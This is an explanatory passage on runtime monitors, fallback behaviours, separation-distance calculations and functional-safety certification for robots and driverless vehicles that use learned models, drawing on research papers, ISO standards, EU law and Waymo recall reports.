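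Zhu and colleagues held back whole tasks to test the first check, but its training data contained all seven types of change. A factory could introduce other types, such as steam in front of the camera, and the results give little indication of how well the check would handle them. The check also runs only once, so it can't respond to a lamp that fails halfway through a task.

### Failed tasks and danger to people

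All the experiments above test whether a monitor can recognise a run in which the robot fails its task. Most involve an arm at a table, and a failure usually means a dropped block or a badly folded rope. The scores don't measure how close the robot came to a person, how fast it moved or how hard it pressed on anything.

Those measurements could give very different results. If an arm completed its task but swung close to a technician, a monitor that flagged the run would be counted as raising a false alarm. An arm that stops halfway has failed its task, but it may be safer than one that finishes.

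Erratic movement is the closest thing to a measure of danger. Agia wants to catch it quickly because it can lead to collisions, and Seligmann and colleagues say their consistency score detects dangerous robot behavior. Neither reports a separate detection rate for dangerous runs.

FIPER's design shows how the two aims can conflict. If a person reaches into the scene, the images may become unfamiliar while the policy continues to plan the same motion with little uncertainty. FIPER would not raise an alarm, because it requires both unfamiliar images and uncertain actions. This rule makes sense when the robot often succeeds in unfamiliar scenes, but it is poorly suited to protecting people.

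These monitors can also be slow to detect a failure, because they mostly update when the policy makes a new plan. If a policy carries out eight actions between plans, at ten actions a second, up to 0.8 seconds can pass before the monitor examines a new image. An arm moving at 1 metre per second covers 80 cm in that time. Seligmann and colleagues say that robots working around people cannot depend on VLA-FAIL's predictions alone for safety.

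## What should the machine do after an alarm?

After an alarm, a machine needs a fallback, a simpler behaviour that is safer than carrying on. It can slow down, stop, back away, switch to a simpler controller or ask a person for help. Each of these can be the wrong choice. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, points out that detecting a problem alone does not prevent harm, and that a robot that has stopped safely has still not resumed its task.

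### Slowing, stopping and backing away

Slowing down gives the machine more time and makes a collision less severe, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact, which would have removed at least seven-eighths of its kinetic energy. But a machine that slows down and keeps going will still reach whatever is ahead of it.

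Stops differ in what happens to the power. The simplest kind cuts power to the motors at once, and springs close the brakes on the joints. This works even when the software has crashed, but the arm can sag before the brakes grip. If they take a tenth of a second, an arm in free fall would drop about 5 cm. Friction in the gears usually reduces this, but a few centimetres is enough to crush a finger under a heavy casting. A gripper that holds its load with an electromagnet, or with suction from an electric pump, may also drop the load when it loses power.

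In another kind of stop, the motors bring the arm to rest and stay on to hold it there, while a separate circuit checks that it doesn't move. This suits an arm holding a heavy load, as long as the motors and their electronics still work. Engineers can also combine the two kinds of stop by using the motors to bring the arm to rest and then cutting their power.

Either kind of stop can leave someone trapped. In the 1984 die-casting death, the stalled robot kept pressing on the man's chest, and locked brakes would have held him there too. ISO 10218-2, a robot standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025), covers trapping and movement without drive power, as well as emergency, protective and normal stops.

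A robot arm that backs away after an alarm might free a trapped person, but it can also hit somebody behind it. A truck that reverses after an alarm needs rear sensors. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot carrying a mug. The robot can set the mug down only if there is a suitable surface and a clear path to it.

A stopped vehicle can be a hazard, depending on where it stops. A driverless truck stopped in front of a fire exit blocks people's escape, and a mine truck that stops in a dust cloud may be hit by the truck behind.

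A humanoid robot may fall over if its motors lose power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride, so engineers have to plan for the longest time they have measured. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) presents a monitor that switches a humanoid to a balancing policy when a fall looks likely or the prediction is very uncertain. Under the hardest simulated pushes, the torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a confident prediction of a fall. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 93 cm in that time, so even someone who reacted instantly might not get clear of the robot.

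### How far away must a person be?

A robot that works near people without a fence can measure how far away they are, slow down as they approach and stop before they reach it. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. Annex L of the current ISO 10218-2 gives the required separation distance. The annex is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must apply it. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces the annex to an earlier technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which the 2025 revision largely absorbed.

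*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the distance, for constant speeds and steady braking, as

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + v_r² / (2a) + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot takes to brake, and a is its deceleration. C allows for a hand or arm that gets past the sensor before the sensor responds. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

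In the paper's example, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and a robot moves at 1.0 metres per second. The reaction time is 0.2 seconds. The robot slows at 2 metres per second squared, so braking takes half a second.

| What the distance has to cover | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × 0.7 | 1.12 |
| The robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 |
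| The robot moves while braking | 1.0² / (2 × 2) | 0.25 |
| Margins (C + Z_d + Z_r) | assumed | 0.33 |
| Total | | 1.90 |

During any extra reaction time, the person and the robot both keep moving towards each other at full speed. If the stop depends on a monitor that needs 0.4 seconds more, the distance grows by

(1.6 + 1.0) × 0.4 = 1.04 metres

which brings the total to 2.94 metres. If the cell has no room for that, the robot must slow down. To fit the original 1.90 metres with the slower monitor, its speed would have to drop from 1.0 to about 0.4 metres per second.

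This makes many of the monitors for robot policies unsuitable for protecting people. The vision-language model in Agia's Sentinel took 14 seconds on average to answer, which would add 36 metres to the distance. If a separate laser scanner stops the robot whenever someone comes too close, the policy monitor's delay no longer counts towards the distance, so a slow monitor can still be used to check whether the task has failed.

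For machinery in general, ISO (2024) sets out how to position safeguards in ISO 13855. Motion and Mechatronics, a trade publication, gives its formula as

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

where K is the person's approach speed, T is the overall response time, D_DS is how far a body part can reach past the safeguard before it reacts, and Z covers supplementary distances. If a robot standard such as ISO 10218-2 sets different requirements, the robot standard takes precedence.

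ISO 13855 excludes people who run, jump or fall towards the machine. If the person in the example ran at 4 metres per second, the required distance would be 3.58 metres instead of 1.90.

The simplest systems use fixed zones. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner with an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when someone enters the inner field. In the outer one, its speed rises in a straight line with the person's distance d:

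speed = full speed × (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

where d₀ and d₁ are the edges of the inner and outer fields. With edges at 2 and 4 metres, the robot runs at half speed when someone is 3 metres away.

Systems that keep recalculating a robot's allowed speed can still stop it far too often. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) simulated 15,000 seconds of pick-and-place work near a moving person. With the standard calculation, the robot averaged 15% of its normal speed and completed 41 laps of its route.

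Parma and colleagues let the robot swerve instead of only slowing down. They also predict the closest approach from the person's acceleration. Their first controller completed 994 laps but strayed far from the planned path, which could confuse a worker or make the arm hit nearby equipment. A second version, which limits how far each joint may deviate, cut the average path error by 63% in simulation and by about half on a real UR10e arm. When it can't find a safe command, it brakes as hard as the motors allow. The controllers all ran on the same recording of a person's movements, so the tests don't show how people behave around an arm that swerves.

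### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Nobody can prove that a large learned policy will always choose a safe action. The simplex architecture avoids this problem by pairing the policy with a much simpler controller whose behaviour engineers can verify, such as one that brakes in a straight line. The learned policy normally drives the machine, but a switch hands control to the simple controller when the machine nears the point where braking would no longer keep it safe.

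The timing of the switch is the difficult part. If a truck moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop. If the switch checks the distance every tenth of a second, the truck may travel another 20 cm between checks. The learned policy can therefore keep control only while the distance d to the nearest obstacle satisfies

d ≥ v² / (2a) + v × Δt = 2.2 metres

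The real limit would be larger, to allow for the brakes' reaction time and errors in d. If the switch waits until the obstacle is 1.9 metres away, the truck will hit it even though the braking controller works perfectly.

Another design corrects the policy's command instead of replacing it. A safety filter selects the command closest to the policy's that keeps the machine within its limits. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* describes this as a guarantee that the machine keeps the required distance whatever the policy outputs.

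That guarantee applies to the distance the software calculates. If the calculation uses the same camera model that failed to find the worker carrying foam board, the nearest obstacle it reports may be the wall at the end of the aisle, 30 metres away. A filter then has nothing to correct, and the switch leaves the policy in control even though the simple controller would have stopped the truck in time.

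*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* gives a similar example, in which a knock shifts a mobile robot's camera. The software then places an obstacle further from the robot's path than it is, so the planner leaves too little room. As the robot turns, the obstacle moves out of view, and no new image can correct the mistake. A collision monitor that uses the same wrong position will accept the route. A proximity sensor on a different mount could prevent a collision if it covers the right area and reacts soon enough.

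A fault in something both sensors share, such as a power supply or clock, can still make the second sensor fail. A correct measurement can also be too old, for example if a person steps into a corridor after the robot has checked that it is clear. The switch therefore needs to know when the sensor took the measurement, because the software may have only just processed old data.

### Keeping an escape route ready

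A braking controller is enough if the machine can safely stop anywhere. A drone cannot, and a truck that stops beside a fire exit may block it. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a planner that always maintains a fallback plan the machine can follow after its learned perception has failed.

1. The engineers list the measurements that will remain accurate when the learned perception fails. For an aircraft on the ground, this might be only its speed, measured at the wheels.
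2. They identify a recovery set, a group of states in which the machine can stay safe indefinitely with those measurements alone. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a state.
3. They choose how large an error in the learned perception the planner should tolerate.
4. At every step, the planner calculates a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan must avoid every known hazard and end in the recovery set, for any perception error within the tolerance and any expected disturbance, such as wind.
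5. Both plans must begin with the same action. The machine carries it out, and if the monitor then raises an alarm, the rest of the stored fallback plan is still valid.

After the alarm, the machine follows a plan it made beforehand, so it doesn't have to work out an escape using images it can no longer trust.

One of their simulations shows how this changes normal behaviour. A drone has to cross a busy road and may make an emergency landing on either side but not on the road. As it approaches, the planner keeps a landing place on the near side within reach, and the drone slows down. It crosses only when the planner has found a fallback route to the far side. A second drone, which looked for a landing place only after its vision failed, came down on the road. Both drones had a perfect failure detector, so the simulation tested only the planning.

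The same idea could keep a warehouse truck from stopping in front of a fire exit. The planner would let the truck start past the exit only if it could get clear using its wheel sensors alone. The hazards in the simulations were all fixed, such as the ground and the edge of a runway, but a person could step into the truck's stored route, so the truck would still need a scanner to stop it for people.

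For the alarm itself, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone calibrate a threshold on recorded perception failures. If the calibration allows a miss rate of δ and uses N recorded failures, the chance that the machine stays within its limits throughout a run is at least

1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − D

D measures how much the failures during use differ from the recorded ones, from 0 for identical conditions to 1 for no overlap. With δ at 5% and 49 recorded failures, the guarantee is 93% if D is 0 but 63% if D is 0.3. Engineers usually can't calculate a tight upper bound on D, so the guarantee is weakest in conditions that nobody foresaw.

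Tests of the full system in 2023 used a simulated aircraft that had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line while taxiing along a runway. A network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. It had been trained on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, and in many of the tests the weather worsened partway through. The alarm score was an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the fallback was to brake to a stop.

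The team calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. The miss rate stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting, with almost no false alarms even when that limit was as low as 5%. With the limit at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which it stopped would otherwise have ended in failure, and the remaining stops were unnecessary.

The guarantee held so well because the calibration and test runs drew on the same mixture of weather. The simulation also counted a stopped aircraft as safe, but at a working airport another aircraft might be about to land on that runway. The method provides no way to return to normal operation once the fallback has started.

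### Later tests, some on real robots

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) presents FORTRESS, a system for choosing a safe place to go. It finds possible landing places for a drone, such as flat roofs, works out which areas are dangerous, for example because of heat or construction work, and plans a route around those areas. In a simulated city, its landing plans were safer and succeeded more often than those of an earlier method that ignored such dangers. FORTRESS was also run on a real drone. But it relies on learned models to recognise the dangers, so it is less independent of learned perception than the 2023 design.

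*RoboMonitor* (2026) tests recovery from failed tasks. When its monitor detects a failure, the robot carries out a recovery that engineers prepared in advance. On a real robot that packed reels, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of those 15. It completed 35 of 40 trials and never started an unnecessary recovery, though with only 40 trials, the true rate of false triggers could still be as high as about 7%. The monitor needs about 0.2 seconds to process each stretch of video. If the robot relied on it to stop for people, that delay would add roughly half a metre to the separation distance in the earlier example.

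*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* also demonstrates the switch to the balancing policy on a real humanoid, the G1. The demonstration shows that the switch can work outside simulation, but not how often it prevents a fall.

### Waymo's cars in floods, a power cut and closed lanes

Factories rarely publish evidence about how fallbacks perform in everyday use, but Waymo's recalls provide some. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road that no car could have crossed and entered the water at reduced speed. The flood swept it into a creek (Ferrell, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*).

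Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that, on roads with higher speed limits, could detect standing water and slow down but then fail to stop, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). The weak point was the response. Slowing down makes sense while a machine gathers more information, but engineers also have to decide what it does if it still can't tell whether the way ahead is passable. If the water is deep, the car has to stop or take another route. As an interim measure, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive in bad weather, which keeps them away from floods but doesn't improve their response.

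During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Stopping may have been reasonable for each car, since it avoided entering a junction without working signals, but many cars stopping at once obstructed other road users, potentially including ambulances and fire engines. A warehouse could have the same problem if one failed lamp or wireless link stopped all its trucks in the main aisle.

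In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. Motor1 reports at least 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix.

The problem seems to have continued after that recall. In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones, and Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, says Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. Waymo said these incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

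The other recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A machine that takes instructions from people needs a rule for what to do when it loses sight of them. For example, if a driverless truck is following a worker's hand signals at a loading dock and a pallet hides the worker, the truck should not assume that the last signal still applies or that the worker has left.

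Updating the software does not always fix the problem. NHTSA is also investigating Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, and most of these violations happened after Waymo said its remedy was in place.

### Handing over to a person

Asking a person for help works best when the machine has already reached a safe state. The person has to notice the alert, work out what is wrong and decide what to do. If that takes five seconds, a truck moving at 2 metres per second travels 10 metres. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* lists three ways human supervision can fail: the operator misunderstands which mode the machine is in, receives the alert too late, or lacks clear authority to stop the machine. Tesla's late camera warnings, for example, left drivers little time to react.

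Remote operators can also be overwhelmed when a whole fleet needs help at once. Suppose one operator looks after 40 trucks, and each needs a minute of help about once an hour. The operator is busy two-thirds of the time, and most trucks wait no more than a few minutes. If a power cut makes all 40 trucks request help at once, the last one waits almost 40 minutes. Staffing for the average number of requests will therefore be inadequate in an event like a power cut, unless the trucks can clear the aisles and exits without help.

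Frequent false alarms cause alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or stop responding. If only one alarm in eight is real, as in the earlier FIPER example, a worker who dismisses every alarm without looking will usually be right. Sending less urgent alerts to a maintenance list could help by reserving alarms on the floor for problems that need immediate action.

Workers and supervisors may also disable protection that stops the machine too often. In a simulation by Parma and colleagues, the robot completed only 41 laps with the standard calculation, which would put strong pressure on anyone with a production target. Taping over a sensor or bridging a switch restores the output but removes the protection for anyone who gets in the way.

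Fewer unnecessary stops would reduce the temptation. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposes tracking where people walk in a cell, then adjusting the robot's speed and the protective field to match. If most stops come from people using a path that crosses a corner of the field, a slightly slower robot with a smaller field may finish more work. The new field must still protect someone who arrives from an unusual direction, which the recorded movements may not include.

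Restarting needs as much care as stopping, because many workers have died while clearing jams or cleaning sensors. ISO 13855 requires extra measures against a restart wherever a person can stand entirely inside the protected area. It also specifies how to place the safeguards and the reset button so that nobody can reach the button from inside. *Physical AI* adds that, before a robot proposes its next action, it should confirm that the area is clear and its load is stable, and check what remains of the task. In OSHA's example of the contractor who cleaned a sensor's reflector, the robot started moving as soon as the sensor worked again, while he was still in its path.

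## What must a manufacturer prove before such a machine is used?

A protective function keeps people from harm, for example by stopping a truck when someone steps in front of it. Before selling a machine with such a function, a manufacturer normally has to show that it fails very rarely. Functional safety, the discipline that produces this evidence, developed around parts that break and software that engineers can specify in full. It is poorly suited to person detectors that use machine learning, because they can miss someone even when nothing is broken.

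### How functional safety counts failures

exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) shows the usual calculation for Sonair's ADAR, an ultrasonic sensor that stops a machine when a person, a body part or a hazardous object above a set size is in a protective zone. The certificate gives failure rates in FIT, the number of failures per billion hours.

| Type of failure | Rate (FIT) |
|---|---|
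| Safe | 394 |
| Dangerous, but found by the sensor's self-tests | 2,801 |
| Dangerous and not found | 150 |

The self-tests find about 95% of the dangerous faults, and the machine can then go to a safe state. The remaining 150 FIT equal 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 6.7 million hours.

Two standards turn such rates into grades. ISO 13849, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, uses performance levels from a to e. Level c allows fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours and level d fewer than one. IEC 61508, a broader standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that works continuously, the limit is ten dangerous failures per million hours at SIL 1 and one at SIL 2. The ADAR reaches level d and SIL 2.

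These rates cover only hardware. KAN (2021), a German commission that represents workplace safety in standards work, explains that traditional methods assume that only hardware has random faults. Software doesn't wear out, and a programming mistake usually gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise. Engineers therefore write down what the program must do, review the code and test it against each requirement. The ADAR's certificate also includes a rating of how well Sonair's design process guards against such mistakes.

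Nobody can fully specify which patterns of pixels make up a person, so the training images serve as the specification. A detector can miss a worker behind a sheet of foam board even when all the circuits work and the code runs as written. KAN considers the traditional methods adequate for simple AI but unsuitable for more complex kinds.

Carmakers use the term "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) for work on hazards that arise because a system isn't good enough for the situation, even though nothing has failed. *Trust Your Generator* (2024) contrasts SOTIF with ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for malfunctions, and puts the detection of inputs outside a model's scope under SOTIF. Engineers list the conditions that could trigger a dangerous error, such as low sun or dark clothing, and test each one. They also search for conditions they haven't listed, for example by driving in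 many different places.

The SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, applies to road vehicles. The nearest equivalent for machinery is IEC 62998, which covers sensors that protect people. According to the preview from BSI, the British standards body, it deals with how dependably a sensor detects what it should and includes tests of environmental influences indoors and outdoors. iTeh Standards' *Varnost strojev* (2026) lists a draft of a new edition.

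### How long would a test have to run?

Suppose a detector has λ dangerous failures per hour on average. The chance that it gets through T hours without one is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that λ is below one in a million, the test must be long enough that a detector with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3.0 / 0.000001 = 3 million hours

The test would take 342 years with one truck running day and night, or about 3.4 years with a hundred trucks. A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the required total to about 4.7 million hours.

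The result holds only for the conditions tested. If the trucks spent 0.1% of the time in dense fog, the test included 3,000 hours of it. Having no failures in those hours shows only that the failure rate in fog is below about one per 1,000 hours. The manufacturer also needs new evidence after retraining the model.

Running a detector in an empty aisle also provides little evidence of how well it finds people. Suppose 100 people a day walk into a protected zone, and every missed person counts as a dangerous failure. The SIL 1 limit then allows one miss in about 417,000 entries. A detector that finds 99.9% of people would miss people about 400 times as often as the limit allows. Showing that a detector meets the limit would take about 1.25 million entries without a miss, or 34 years at that site.

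Simulation can produce encounters much faster, but the results are only as good as the match between simulated and real images. Engineers are also unlikely to simulate a condition that hasn't occurred to them.

### Voluntary standards

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. In the EU, once the Commission lists a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, the law presumes that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may use another method but has to justify it.

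ISO 10218 has one part for the robot and another for the complete robot cell. The 2025 edition states the requirements for protective functions more explicitly than the previous one. Manufacturers can use ISO 13849 to show that the controls that carry out those functions are reliable enough.

In 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. The report describes the properties and risks of AI and methods for using it in safety functions, according to DIN Media's *Artificial intelligence* (2024). Technical reports give information rather than requirements, so a product cannot pass or fail one. ISO and IEC have also been working on TS 22440, a specification with requirements.

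An earlier report, iTeh Standards' *CEN ISO/TR 22100-5* (2022), applies ordinary machine risk assessment to machine learning. It lists a packaging robot and a precision herbicide sprayer as examples of uses without safety implications, and driverless vehicles without perimeter safeguards as an example of a use that has them.

### Binding law in Europe and the United States

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives a vision system that detects people as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety.

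Manufacturers assess the conformity of most machines themselves, but safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" are an exception. According to the Danish Technological Institute's *Type testing of machines that use AI for safety functions*, these must undergo EU type-examination, in which an independent body examines the design, although the regulation also allows two other routes that involve an independent body.

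Engineers usually train a model and freeze it before installing it. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that "self-evolving" covers these frozen models as well as those that keep learning in use, but this is one firm's reading, not a ruling. Whether it is right may make little practical difference for person detectors, because the regulation requires an independent assessment of any protective device that detects people unless harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP reports that no harmonised standard yet covers AI under this regulation.

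The AI Act (2024/1689) would have applied to many of the same machines, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of the overlap. It moves machinery to a list of products to which only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly (Council of the EU, 2026).

The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover AI that the AI Act classes as high-risk because it is a safety component of a machine or is itself a machine. They must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on data quality, accuracy, robustness and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP notes that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

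From January 2027 until the additions apply, a learned protective function must meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements, but no detailed AI rules. During that period, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act as evidence of conformity. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), writing before the final act, advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to also consider the state of science and technology to limit liability.

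A model that only chooses what to pick up or grades castings is usually not a safety component, so most of these AI rules don't apply to it. The manufacturer must still assess how the arm could hurt someone when the model is wrong.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a digital change, such as a software update, counts as a substantial modification if the manufacturer had not planned for it and it creates a hazard or raises a risk enough to require new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine.

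The United States has no federal scheme for approving a robot's learned software before sale. OSHA's binding rules apply to employers, who must guard machines, lock out power during servicing and keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. The national version of ISO 10218, ANSI/A3 R15.06, is voluntary. Manufacturers can still face lawsuits over defective products, and courts may consider whether they followed such standards.

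### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers build one for a system with learned components. The engineers start with the hazards, set safety requirements for the whole system, work out what each component must do to meet them, and then gather evidence for each requirement.

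The main claim for a warehouse truck might be that it stops before touching anyone in a dry indoor aisle. The manufacturer could argue that a laser scanner detects anything solid in its protective field, that the truck can stop within the field's length, and that the learned planner cannot override the stop. The evidence would include the scanner's certificate and braking tests with the heaviest load. The argument assumes that the floor stays dry and that no load sticks out past the field. If a wet floor doubles the stopping distance, the braking tests no longer support the claim.

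Hodge and colleagues find uses for OOD detection at several stages:

- When engineers write the specification, they define the ODD and set a measurable target for the detector, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate. "A robust OOD detector" is too vague to test.
- When they collect data, detection methods can reveal gaps in the training set or images that don't belong in it.
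- When the machine is in use, a monitor checks whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold, and logs any violations.

Hodge and colleagues also caution that a detector that uses the model's own features needs little extra computing, but its performance depends on the model's. A separate detector is more independent but often works with only one model, so a new version of the model may need a new detector. They also cite a comparison of 20 detection methods in which unreliable training labels clearly reduced performance, in ways that were hard to predict.

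No measured detection rate covers unforeseen inputs, so the safety case is stronger if the truck would stop for a person even when the monitor raises no alarm.

### Keep the model out of the protective function?

The simplest strategy is to use the learned model for the task and a conventional device to protect people. The manufacturer then doesn't have to prove that the model recognises every worker, and engineers can retrain the model without retesting the protective device, provided the change doesn't affect how the machine moves or stops. Rocking Robots describes the MR-1, a robot sold for use without a fence, whose maker says all its safety features are certified to performance level d. That rating covers the reliability of the safety controls, not the quality of the robot's learned decisions.

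Conventional safety devices have drawbacks. Technický týdeník, a Czech technical weekly, says that laser barriers stop production unnecessarily because they also react to passing carts and even drops of water. It adds that technicians in many plants bypass the locks on safety fences. The article promotes a competing product, but both problems are plausible.

A scanner near the floor may also miss a load that sticks out above it. Outdoors, tall crops or dust can trigger a device that stops the machine for any object. Stopping for people does not prevent some hazards from the task itself. For example, a heavy crate that a learned policy stacks badly may fall on someone an hour later.

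The other strategy is to certify a learned detector as part of the protective function. Because the detector can distinguish a person from a pallet, the machine could keep working when only a pallet is nearby. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* presents a prototype that two German research institutes built for this purpose. In a white paper on dependable person detection, Fraunhofer IKS says technical and legislative challenges still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical settings.

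Safety-equipment maker Pilz also objects, in Computer & Automation's *Industrial AI at SPS*, that every reaction of a safety system must have a justification, but nobody can fully trace how a complex model reaches a decision. This makes it hard to investigate why a detector missed something, although traceability alone would not make the detector accurate.

Some manufacturers sell the learned detector as an assistance system, which adds protection but does not replace the required safeguards. The German accident insurers' association, DGUV, states as a principle that AI in such a system "cannot be rated as a safety function". According to its magazine, DGUV Forum, assistance systems let workplaces benefit from AI without a rigorous safety proof. But a driver who hears a warning every time someone walks behind the machine may stop checking the mirrors.

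For most indoor robots, it is better to keep the model out of the protective function, because the evidence for conventional devices is much stronger. Certifying a learned detector makes more sense where no conventional device would work, but those places often have the most varied conditions to test.

### What existing certificates cover

At least one company has announced a certified person detector that uses machine learning and can stop a machine. The Czech company Invanta says in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its camera sensor, NeuraSafe, meets SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. Technický týdeník names TÜV as the certifier and says the sensor can slow a robot when someone enters an outer zone and stop it when they enter an inner one. Invanta itself claims that the sensor is the first of its kind in the world.

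SIL 1 is the lowest of the four levels, so that rating alone would not qualify the sensor for a function that requires SIL 2. Neither account includes a miss rate for people or lists the lighting, clothing and postures the certificate covers. A buyer would need the certificate and safety manual to find out.

*Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026), from the German scheme DGUV Test, sets out tests for driver-warning cameras on construction and farm machines. A test person stands or kneels in at least 20 positions, and stands partly hidden in at least ten more, with and without high-visibility clothing. The system must detect the person and give a warning every time. It must also ignore a cylinder about the size of a small barrel, even when a high-visibility vest covers it.

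The machine stays still throughout the tests, which exclude heavy rain, dust, fog, smoke and people lying on the ground. Counting the different poses and clothing, the tests require a minimum of roughly 100 trials with a person. A detector that misses 3% of people would still pass 100 independent trials about one time in 20. The scheme does require the system to show the driver clearly when detection has stopped working, including when environmental conditions are the cause.

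LUIS, a camera maker, says its EDGE AI camera passed under this scheme in March 2025, before the current edition took effect. The certificate supports its use as a warning aid, not as a replacement for a protective stop.

The saw maker Altendorf has a certified system for a narrower task, HAND GUARD, which uses cameras and AI to detect hands near the blade of a sliding table saw. To earn Germany's GS safety mark, it had to work at hand speeds of up to 2 metres per second, reach performance level c and detect hands with "appropriate" reliability. Detection reliability was a separate condition from the performance level, which suggests that the testers did not treat reliable electronics as proof of reliable recognition. Altendorf's *HAND GUARD* (2026) still calls the product a "safety assistance system".
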